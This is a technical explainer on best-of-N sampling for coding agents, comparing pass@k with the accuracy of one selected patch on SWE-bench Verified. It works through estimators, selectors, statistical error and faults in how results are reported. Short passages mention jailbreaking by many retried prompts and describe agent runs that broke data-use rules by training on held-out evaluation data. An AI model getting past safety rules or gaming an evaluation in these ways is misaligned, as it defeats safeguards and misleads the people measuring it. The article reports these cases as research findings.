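# Best-of-N sampling for coding agents: the gap between pass@k and the accuracy of one selected attempt

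## Repeated attempts at a bug fix, and why one must be chosen

Best-of-N sampling means running an AI system several times on the same task and submitting one of the results. It suits coding agents, which are AI systems that work on software with little supervision, because two runs on the same bug often end differently. The method helps only to the extent that a person or program can tell which run fixed the bug, which is hard on ordinary software tasks. The share of bugs fixed by the submitted result stays below the share fixed by at least one run, and researchers disagree about why.

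### What an attempt consists of

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is ordinary software that writes the model's prompts, runs the commands in the model's output and feeds the results back for the next step. When Anthropic ran its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on bug-fixing tasks in 2024, its scaffold offered only two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Some scaffolds do more. SWE-agent, as described in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks the code for errors. The same model, GPT-4o, solved 23% of tasks with SWE-agent and 33.2% with another scaffold, Agentless.

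An attempt is one complete run of an agent on a task, from the bug report to a final patch, which is a list of lines to delete and add. In Anthropic's example, the agent looked over the repository, wrote a short script to reproduce the reported fault, ran it and saw the fault. It then edited the source code, reran the script and submitted the patch after 12 steps. Other attempts took more than 100 turns, and some continued until they filled the model's context window.

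The trajectory of an attempt is the record of its steps. It can end with a confident report of success even when the patch is wrong. Anthropic uses a flight-booking agent to distinguish the transcript from the outcome. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### One task from bug report to verdict

Much of the research on coding agents uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from the public history of open-source Python projects. According to the SWE-bench documentation, each task's record contains the issue text (the bug report), an identifier for the starting version of the code, the human fix, the tests that came with that fix, and two lists of test names. In the documentation, the human fix has the note "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem". The agent gets the issue and the code.

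One of the 500, labelled django__django-11099, concerns Django, a framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a report on the project's bug tracker, Grosse pointed out that two validators check usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The pattern is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols, but in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so a username ending in a newline is accepted. Grosse proposed `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead.

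The agent starts with this text, a copy of Django from before the repair, and possibly a few instructions. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, the prompt also gives a token budget, the available tools, and an instruction not to modify the tests.

The human fix changed `$` to `\Z` in both validators but kept the opening `^`, which Grosse had proposed changing to `\A`. According to the ticket's log, a developer confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting and went back to `^`. An agent that copied Grosse's proposal exactly would therefore produce a patch that behaves the same as the human fix, but a grader that compared the text of the patches would reject it.

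After the attempt ends, the grader applies the patch and runs the two sets of hidden tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The agent sees neither set. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the unrepaired code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if every test in both sets passes.

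For the username bug, a fail-to-pass test must give the validator a name ending in a newline and check that it is rejected. OpenAI prints the corresponding test for another task, from the algebra library SymPy. The issue is that the call `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashes, and the added test line checks that the same call returns the right expression. On that task, an agent that turns the reporter's example into a test has more or less reconstructed the hidden one. The hidden test is harder to reconstruct from many other issues, and how far the hidden tests can be trusted is disputed.

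### The 500 tasks and their standing

SWE-bench Verified is a filtered version of SWE-bench, an older benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 of those tasks. Three developers labelled each task separately, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault, such as a vague issue or a test that would reject valid solutions. This removed 68.3% of the tasks examined. From the rest, OpenAI kept as many long tasks as possible and filled the remaining places at random.

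Most of the resulting tasks are small. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Brand and Denain report that the human fixes for the under-15-minute tasks change five lines on average. They also note that Django alone supplies nearly half the tasks, and five repositories supply over 80%. The benchmark therefore measures how often an agent succeeds at short, clearly described repairs in well-known Python code.

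SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the newest models. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. It cited faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats that reversal as the most visible case of a wider problem with coding benchmarks. The benchmark is still useful for studying repeated attempts because many researchers have run many agents on it.

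### Why two attempts at the same bug differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most likely one. Each drawn token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next one, so one different draw changes all the probabilities after it. In an agent, a different sentence can also lead to a different command, which returns different output for the model to use in its next step.

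*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examined how repeated attempts at the same task diverge, using 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. With DeepSWE-preview in a minimal scaffold, two trajectories on the same task typically diverged at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through. At temperature 0, where the software should always choose the most likely token, they typically diverged at token 56. They still diverged because rounding in the arithmetic and the grouping of requests on shared hardware shift the probabilities slightly.

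Their clearest example is another Django task. In *Paginator just implement the __iter__ function*, mlhamel asks for a method that lets programmers loop directly over the pages of a paginated list, and includes the three lines of code that would do it. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one began planning to search for the Paginator class and the other to check the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file whose path it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. Both found the right file. The first run inserted the supplied code in a place where it broke Python's syntax, and failed. The second read more of the surrounding code and succeeded.

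Such reversals are common. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development tasks, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 gave opposite results on 113 of 980 tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one mid-range model on 32 test scenarios: 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. On a small benchmark, this variation can change the overall score substantially. On the leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the scores of two runs of one agent with Claude Opus 4.1 differ by 14 percentage points, or seven tasks.

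Stronger models are still unreliable on hard tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) gave seven frontier models five runs at each of 100 larger engineering tasks, chosen to be hard for them. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. That count includes both tasks a model never solves and tasks it solves occasionally, so it doesn't show how much a second attempt would help.

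Lowering the temperature is a poor remedy for randomness. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold, it solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Temperature made no significant difference for another model, Devstral-2. Attempts vary in any case, and the alternative is to use that variation by making several attempts and choosing one.

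### Sample, score, submit one

Best-of-N does so in three steps:

1. The agent makes N separate attempts at the task, each from a fresh copy of the repository. Together they form the pool. (Formulas usually write k for N.)
2. A selector, which may be a fixed rule, a set of tests, a language model or some mixture of these, scores or compares the patches in the pool.
3. The patch that comes out on top goes to the grader, and the rest go in the bin.

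Choosing well among several attempts could raise accuracy substantially. With a second, richer scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), and at least one of five attempts passed the hidden tests in 52.9% of tasks (pass@5). Picking one of the five at random would still solve 34.4% on average, so any improvement has to come from the selection step. The success rate of the patch selected from k attempts is called best@k.

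On the SWE-bench leaderboard, systems that run several attempts or add a review stage have long competed with single-attempt agents. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2025) examined 67 approaches from the leaderboards and treat verifying patches and ranking them as separate phases of the repair process. Brand and Denain still recommend watching the single-attempt score, because extra attempts cost money and most users of coding tools see only one attempt.

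A selector that plays fair must work without the hidden tests and without the human fix. It may use:

- the issue text, which is the only statement of what the patch ought to do;
- the repository as it stood before the repair;
- the tests already in the repository, which it can run against every patch;
- new tests that it writes itself from the issue;
- the patches in the pool and their trajectories, including any points on which the attempts agree.

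The grader checks that a patch fixes the bug and that it preserves old behaviour, and the existing tests are much better for checking the second. Pass-to-pass tests come from the repository's own suite, so a selector that runs the suite can catch many patches that break old behaviour. But those tests passed while the bug was present, so they will still pass if a patch leaves it in place. To judge whether the bug is fixed, the selector has to write its own tests or read the code. The agent's final message is weak evidence. Anthropic observed that its model often mistook a failed attempt for a success because it could not see the grader's tests.

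### Tasks where recognising an answer is easy

In some fields, choosing the right attempt takes hardly any work. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the rules. Someone who wants a formal proof can run an agent a thousand times and keep the first proof that the checker accepts. Because the checker identifies any correct proof among the attempts, best@k equals pass@k. The same is true of a programming exercise that comes with its full set of grading tests.

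Other tasks provide a usable but imperfect score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights. The agents could score each version on 100,000 labelled flights, and the researchers scored the final programs on a million others that no agent saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting code scored 0.7148. Choosing whichever of three attempts scored highest on the agents' flights raised the score on the unseen flights by a median of 0.0081 over a single attempt (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098).

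Even here, choosing a run took some care. Ten of 312 runs had broken the rules on data use, for instance by training on the flights meant for evaluation, and the seven highest hidden scores all came from those ten. The researchers excluded them before picking the best run.

A bug report doesn't come with a way to check or score a patch. There are four views of why a correct patch may not be submitted, even after repeated attempts. The first is that the pool often contains a correct patch that a better selector would have picked. The second is that any checker that accepts some wrong patches puts a limit on the success rate that more attempts can't raise. The third is that the agent seldom or never writes a correct patch for the tasks that remain unsolved. The fourth is that choosing at the end is too late, and that the effort should go into steering attempts while they run or combining their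 results.

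## How the gap is measured

Deciding between these views requires three success rates on the same tasks. Pass@1 is the average success rate over all attempts. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes the hidden tests. Best@k counts a task as solved only if the patch that the selector picks passes those tests.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls pass@k "coverage." Another common name is "oracle accuracy," after an imaginary selector that uses the hidden tests to pick a correct patch whenever the pool contains one.

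Three more quantities follow from these rates:

- Headroom is pass@k minus pass@1, the gain that perfect selection would bring.
- The selection gap is pass@k minus best@k, the part of the headroom lost in choosing.
- Recovery is best@k minus pass@1, divided by the headroom. It is the fraction of the possible gain that the selector achieves.

### Five tasks worked by hand

The table below uses invented data for five tasks, with four attempts at each. One selector runs tests it has written, and the other picks the longest patch.

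| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Test-based pick | Longest patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 (pass) | 3 (pass) |
| B | pass | pass | fail | pass | 2 (pass) | 3 (fail) |
| C | fail | pass | fail | fail | 4 (fail) | 1 (fail) |
| D | fail | fail | pass | pass | 4 (pass) | 3 (pass) |
| E | fail | fail | fail | fail | 2 (fail) | 4 (fail) |

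Ten of the 20 attempts pass, so pass@1 is 50%. Four of the five tasks have at least one passing attempt, so pass@4 is 80% and the headroom is 30 points.

A random pick succeeds with probability 1 on task A, 0.75 on B, 0.25 on C, 0.5 on D and 0 on E, so it solves an expected 2.5 of the five tasks, or 50%. This expected accuracy always equals pass@1, because the chance of picking a correct patch on a task is the share of its attempts that are correct.

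The test-based selector solves A, B and D, so its best@4 is 60%. Its selection gap is 20 points and its recovery is 10/30, or 33%. The longest-patch rule solves only A and D, so its best@4 is 40%, ten points below chance, and its recovery is −33%.

In practice, a selector can do worse than chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had Codex, an early OpenAI model, write many versions of short Python functions, and chose one version by the probability Codex assigned to its text. Choosing by total log probability could do slightly worse than a random pick. Every token adds a negative number to the total, so this rule favours short programs. Choosing by average log probability per token worked better. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single try, and picking the try with the best average out of 100 raised this to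 44.5%. Perfect selection would have given 77.5%, so the recovery was 17% of the possible gain.

Recovery can fall even as results improve. Suppose that doubling the pool in the invented example raises best@k from 60% to 62% and pass@k from 80% to 90%. Recovery drops from 33% to 30% because the headroom has grown faster than the gain. Recovery is also unstable when the headroom is small, since a difference of one or two tasks can change it substantially. For both reasons, recovery should be reported with the underlying rates.

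### Estimating pass@k by counting

The four attempts in the table also give an estimate of pass@2. Task C has six possible pairs of attempts, and three of them include the one that passes, so its pass@2 is 1/2. On task D, every pair except attempts 1 and 2 includes a passing patch, so pass@2 is 5/6. It is 1 on tasks A and B, where every pair includes a passing patch, and 0 on task E, where no pair does. The average over the five tasks is 67%.

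The same count works for any number of attempts. Suppose an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. A choice of k attempts contains no correct patch only if all k come from the n − c wrong ones, and there are C(n − c, k) such choices. The share of choices with at least one correct patch is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

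If fewer than k attempts are wrong, every set of k attempts includes a correct patch, so the pass@k estimate is 1. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator. Researchers compute it for each task and then average over tasks.

If two of eight attempts are correct and the pool size is four, there are C(8, 4) = 70 possible pools, of which C(6, 4) = 15 contain only wrong patches. The pass@4 estimate is therefore 1 − 15/70, or 0.786. Using the observed success rate, c/n = 0.25, as a shortcut gives only 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, or 0.684.

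The two results differ because the shortcut puts each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failure can be counted more than once. With the shortcut, the probability of four failures is 6/8 × 6/8 × 6/8 × 6/8 = 0.316. When the four attempts must all be different, it is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 = 0.214.

The figure of 0.786 is an estimate of the task's true pass@4. If each attempt had a 25% chance of success, the true value would be 0.684, which is what the shortcut gives. But a researcher sees only that two of eight attempts succeeded, and another eight attempts by the same agent might yield none, one or three. Averaged over all such batches, the counting formula gives the true 0.684, while the shortcut gives 0.607. Any four of the eight attempts are a fair sample of four independent attempts, so the counting formula is right on average. The shortcut is too low on average because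 an unlucky batch lowers its result by more than an equally lucky batch raises it. Chen and colleagues found that some of this shortfall remained even with more than five times as many attempts as the pool size.

Using a benchmark's overall pass@1 in the shortcut is a much worse error. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the scaffold of that name, reports an average pass@1 of 17.94% over six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. With that average, the shortcut gives a pass@6 of 69.5%, but the actual pass@6 was 32.67%. The estimate is too high because it assumes every task has the same chance of success. Tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so an agent that has failed a task once is likely to fail it again.

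### Limiting submissions: from n@k to best@k

Researchers were separating attempts from submissions before coding agents became common. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, wrote up to a million programs per problem. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports n@k, the percentage of problems solved when the system writes k programs but submits only n of them to the hidden tests. The limit, usually ten submissions, stood in for the contest penalty for wrong answers and prevented a system from raising its score by trying program after program on the hidden tests. In this notation, pass@k is k@k and best@k is 1@k.

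AlphaCode first discarded programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) gives an exact formula for n@k with this kind of filter. For one submission, it reduces to the probability that at least one of the k programs passes the filter, multiplied by the share of filter-passing programs that are correct. If three of the eight attempts in the earlier example pass the filter, including both correct ones, the probability of success with a pool of four is (1 − 5/70) × 2/3, or 0.62. A random pick would succeed with probability 0.25, and a perfect pick with probability 0.79.

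Most selectors for bug fixes have no such formula, so researchers estimate best@k by drawing many small pools of attempts from a larger stored pool. For example, suppose the test-based selector scores attempt 4 highest on task D in the invented table, followed by 1, 3 and 2. Of the six possible pairs, it picks a failing patch from two (1 with 2, and 1 with 3) and a passing patch from the other four. Its best@2 on this task is 4/6, compared with 3/6 for a random pick and 5/6 for a perfect selector.

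With 16 attempts per task and pools of eight, there are 12,870 possible pools for each task, so researchers draw some at random. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that uses the agent model's internal states. The researchers stored 16 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and, for each pool size, averaged best@k over 200 draws, using saved test results. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), which scores patches against a checklist, used 100 draws for pool sizes below 16. At 16 there is only one possible pool, so averaging doesn't make the result for that size, which such papers usually report first, any more reliable.

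Drawing many pools removes the chance variation from which k attempts are pooled together, but not the variation in the stored attempts themselves, because every draw reuses them. It takes little compute only when the selector scores each patch separately, because a selector that compares or groups patches has to run again on every draw. For AlphaCode's results with grouping, Li and colleagues drew only five subsets for each size and model.

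Comparisons between selectors should use the same stored pool of attempts, because the pool's quality affects best@k as much as the selector does. In Han and colleagues' results, the selection workflow built on DeepSWE-Verifier reached a best@16 of 59.26% on one agent's patches and 49.70% on another's. If two papers had each reported one of these figures under a different selector name, a reader might conclude that one selector was about ten points better. Han and colleagues avoid this by giving every verifier the same 16 attempts from each agent.

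### Statistical error

A success rate on 500 tasks is uncertain because a different 500 tasks would have given a somewhat different rate. For a rate p on N tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). At 75% on 500 tasks, this is 1.94 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±3.8 points (1.96 standard errors). For the difference between two such rates from separate sets of tasks, the 95% margin is about ±5.4 points.

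These margins are probably too narrow for SWE-bench Verified, where nearly half of the 500 tasks come from one repository, Django. The formula treats the tasks as independent, but tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*.

Many published differences between selectors are smaller than 5.4 points, but two selectors can be run on the same tasks and compared with a paired test, which uses only the tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose one selector solves 375 of 500 tasks (75%) and another solves 390 (78%). If only the second succeeds on 20 tasks and only the first succeeds on five, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.004, meaning that a split this uneven would rarely arise by chance. If the split is instead 60 to 45, the p-value is about 0.17, and the same three-point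 lead is weak evidence. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two success rates alone, so a paper needs to publish the outcome for each task.

Repeated runs show how few tasks are really in play. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 four times on all 500 tasks. It solved 85.0%, 86.0%, 84.4% and 84.8%, a standard deviation of 0.68 points. The 95% margin for any one of these runs, which reflects the finite number of tasks, is about 3.1 points. Underneath the steady totals, individual tasks changed:

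| Runs that solved the task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All four | 395 |
| Three | 27 |
| Two | 13 |
| One | 14 |
| None | 51 |

These runs, pooled as four attempts per task, have a pass@1 of 85.05% and a pass@4 of 89.8%, which leaves 4.75 points of headroom. A selector can affect the result only on the 54 tasks with mixed outcomes. Even the worst possible selector would score 79.0%, because all four patches pass on 395 tasks. A selector that recovered half the headroom would gain 2.4 points, which is less than the margin of error on a single run's score, so only a paired comparison would have much chance of detecting the gain.

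Nguyen found the same concentration with a much smaller model. In eight runs on 128 tasks, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and solved ten every time, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35.

A narrow interval from repeated runs can mislead readers. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), five runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified scored between 79.6% and 80.6%, with a 95% interval of 79.5% to 80.5% for the mean. That interval covers further runs on the same 500 tasks, but not the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other bugs. It also doesn't cover the difference between methods, because the paper's other configurations ran only once.

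### Faults in reporting

Some reports take pass@1 from a different run than the pool. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports as its headline result that it recovered 78.3% of the gap between pass@1 and pass@8 on SWE-bench Verified, with a single-attempt score of 67.0%, a best@8 of 76.4% and a pass@8 of 79.0%. The caption to the main figure describes the 67.0% as a separate single-trajectory reference. Recovery would be 74% if the pool's own average were 69%, and 81% if it were 65%, so the conclusion that most of the gap was recovered doesn't depend on this choice.

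Low recoveries are more sensitive to the pass@1 baseline. For one selector on another model's pool, Sunkaraneni and colleagues report a best@k of 67.0%, a pass@k of 79.2% and a recovery of 24%, which implies a pass@1 of about 63.1%. If pass@1 were two points higher, the recovery would fall to 13%.

Comparing attempts sampled at different settings causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues found that one small version of Codex had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. A single attempt at the lower temperature is a sensible practical alternative to sampling 100 times, but it is the wrong baseline for recovery, because the difference would then include the effects of both selection and temperature.

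Tuning on the test tasks makes a selector look better than it is. Many selectors have adjustable settings, such as the score above which they accept a patch. A researcher who tries 20 thresholds on the 500 tasks and reports the best result reports a score that is partly luck. Nguyen's experiments with changes to a small coding agent show how large this effect can be. With each of three changes, the agent scored 1.0 to 6.2 points higher than the unchanged agent on the tasks used for screening. On new tasks, with the pass rule fixed in advance, the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none met the required level of significance. Han and colleagues guard against a related problem by training their filter on repositories that don't appear in the test set.

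Using the best single run as the baseline, instead of the average run, makes a selector look worse. Users can't choose the best run themselves, because identifying it requires the hidden test results. In Ma and colleagues' data, a selector that scored 86.0% would have a recovery of 20% against the average run and zero against the best one. Reporting the best run as the headline score also inflates an agent's results. Three runs of one agent in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) scored 48.8%, 53.6% and 48.8%. The paper reports the mean, 50.4%, which is 3.2 points below the best run.

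The most serious mistake is to present pass@k as the success rate a user would get. Brown and colleagues raised coverage on SWE-bench Lite from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and compared this with the best single-attempt score at the time, 43%. They justify the comparison by noting that unit tests can verify the patches automatically. But the 56% was measured with hidden tests, which a developer with a newly reported bug doesn't have. The developer would have to find a working patch among the 250 candidates some other way.

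## The case that correct patches are found but not chosen

If correct patches are found but not chosen, a better selector would increase the number of solved tasks without a better model or more attempts. Researchers can test this by keeping the pool of attempts fixed, changing only the selection method, and checking whether more tasks are solved.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of this case in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*. They collected the patches submitted by six systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The best system solved 396 of the 500 tasks, but 443 were solved by at least one of the six. On the 47 tasks that only other systems solved, a developer using the best system would have received a wrong patch even though a correct one existed.

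### 250 attempts at each task

Brown and colleagues gave this view its best-known number when they raised coverage on SWE-bench Lite from 15.9% to 56%. They used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, in a scaffold called Moatless Tools, and modified neither. The agent made 250 separate attempts at each task with the same prompt, and no attempt had access to another. The variety came from the temperature, which they set to 1.6 after trying four values on 50 of the tasks. (Some tasks have tests that give inconsistent verdicts, but the trend was the same without them.)

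Coverage rose smoothly with the number of attempts. For this and most of their other experiments, Brown and colleagues describe the rise with the formula

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both constants are negative when coverage rises. With one attempt, k^b equals 1, so exp(a) is pass@1. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%.

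A curve of this form through the two end points, 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250, has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It gives 26.9% at five attempts, where the measured figure was 29.6%, so the shape is roughly right. On this curve, each doubling of the number of attempts adds about five percentage points of coverage, so the second attempt adds about as much as the last 125.

Brown and colleagues also compared costs, using the same scaffold and the prices of the time:

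| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved at least once | Cost for 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

Five attempts with the cheap model beat one attempt with either expensive model, at less than a third of the price, if the hidden tests are used to choose among the five. The 29.62% is a pass@5 rate that assumes this, while the other two rates are pass@1. Picking one of the five at random would solve about 15.9%. A selector would have to recover 59% of the gap between 15.9% and 29.62% to match GPT-4o, and 79% to match Claude. Running the selector would also add to the cost.

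The 56% rests on the same assumption, and Brown and colleagues didn't try a selector on the bug fixes.

### What happened in mathematics

Brown and colleagues tested selectors on mathematics problems, which had no hidden tests to do the selecting. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 solutions to 98.44% with all 10,000. They then compared three ways of choosing one answer per problem, which were taking the most common answer, taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and taking a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy.

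Voting stops improving with more samples because the added coverage comes from problems where correct solutions are rare. When only 1% of the solutions to a problem are correct, the correct answer almost never has the most votes, and sampling more solutions doesn't change its share.

In one check, rare correct answers usually came with sound reasoning, which would have given a careful enough reader some basis for choosing them over wrong ones. To test whether correct answers were lucky guesses, the researchers read 105 solutions with correct final answers from an easier benchmark of school word problems. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them. On the hardest problems, where at most a tenth of the model's answers were right, it was sound in 11 of 15, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong.

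*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined the judgments of 33 reward models and language models, giving more weight to those estimated to be more accurate. With 100 solutions per problem from a larger Llama model on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the first solution was correct 78.0% of the time, and perfect selection would have reached 98.6%. Voting reached 83.0%, recovering 24% of that gap, while the weighted combination reached 93.4%, recovering 75%. The combination therefore recovered most of the accuracy that voting lost, using the same solutions.

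### Why coverage rises so slowly

If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls very fast. At p = 0.1, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after 100. Yet across the whole benchmark, the share of tasks with no successful attempt declines slowly over hundreds of attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to variation in difficulty across tasks. After k attempts, the agent has probably solved the tasks whose single-attempt success rate p is well above 1/k and failed the tasks whose p is well below it. The overall failure rate is therefore close to the share of tasks with p below 1/k, and falls only as fast as that share shrinks when k grows.

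If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate to about a tenth, however many attempts the agent has already made. This is a power law, even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially. More generally, when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(β−1), the failure rate falls as k^(−β). A smaller β means more nearly impossible tasks and a slower decline. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that a power law can arise only from a density of this form near p = 0. Once coverage is high, their law and the earlier formula agree, with b = −β.

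Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on mathematics problems and on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules by trying many versions of a prompt. Llama 3 8B was a useful exception. Every harmful request succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so there was no large group of very hard cases, and the failures fell faster than any power law. They didn't test bug fixing, but the explanation probably applies there too, because bugs also differ widely in difficulty.

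Reaching the 56% with one selected patch per task would be hard, because the tasks that an agent first solves after a hundred or more attempts have very few correct patches. If one patch in 250 is correct, a random pick finds it 0.4% of the time, and a selector must reject the 249 wrong ones.

Forecasting coverage for larger numbers of attempts is also risky. The curve through the two end points reaches 80% coverage at about 24,000 attempts, but 250 attempts per task can't confirm that. If an agent solves a task once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 98% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so 16 attempts can rarely distinguish that task from one the agent can never solve. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per task generally don't determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. In its examples,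 which use mathematics and programming-contest data from Brown and colleagues, results from 16 attempts left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst.

Forecasters get a single number by assuming how difficulty is distributed across tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, assumes a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The forecast's accuracy then depends on how well the assumed distribution describes tasks too hard to have been solved yet.

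### Eight attempts and a working selector

Eight attempts per task is closer to what a developer might pay for. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, ran an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each attempt produced a patch and two sets of tests, one meant to expose the bug and the other to check that existing behaviour still worked.

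Their selector ran each attempt's tests against every attempt's patch. On each attempt's tests, a patch scored 0.3 times the share of bug-exposing tests it passed plus 0.7 times the share of protective tests it passed. The selector averaged each patch's scores and picked the patch with the highest average. When the top averages were within 0.001 of each other, it picked the shortest of those patches.

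The average attempt solved 67.7% of tasks, the selected patch solved 74.8%, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 81.6%. The selector closed 51% of the gap between the average attempt and a perfect selector. The researchers estimate by interpolation that a perfect selector would have matched the 74.8% with about 2.2 attempts, so most of the money spent on eight attempts bought correct patches that went unused.

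The three rates become clearer when the tasks are split by how many of the eight attempts succeeded:

| Attempts that solved the task | Tasks | Expected from a random pick | Solved by the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 234 | 234 | 234 |
| Some | 174 | 104.6 | 140 |
| None | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 338.6 | 374 |

Choosing matters only on the 174 tasks in the second row. The selector submitted a correct patch on 80% of them. A random pick would have been correct 60% of the time, because on average nearly five of the eight attempts at these tasks succeeded. Picking a correct patch here is far easier than finding a single correct one among 250, yet the selector still submitted a wrong patch on 34 tasks.

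Bahrami and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing from the same eight patches. They graded this comparison with their own copy of the benchmark, which gave two more passes than the official service, so the selector's total here is 376.

| Way of choosing | Tasks solved | Rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick (average attempt) | 338.6 | 67.7% | 0% |
| Each patch scored on its own attempt's tests (estimate) | 346 | 69.2% | 11% |
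| Simple ordering rule | 362 | 72.4% | 34% |
| Each patch scored on all attempts' tests | 376 | 75.2% | 54% |
| Perfect selection | 408 | 81.6% | 100% |

These results support the first view. Every row uses the same model, attempts and patches, but choosing with the full selector instead of at random raises the number of solved tasks by 37.

An attempt's own tests helped very little, probably because an agent that misunderstands a bug writes tests with the same misunderstanding. Tests from the other attempts were much more useful.

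The ordering rule used no tests, yet it achieved nearly two-thirds of the full selector's gain. Bahrami and colleagues describe it inconsistently, in one place as taking the first candidate by size and in another as taking the first run. The second description is hard to reconcile with the result, since the best of the eight runs solved only 343 tasks. If the rule does go by size, then choosing patches by length solved 16 more tasks than choosing them with an agent's own tests.

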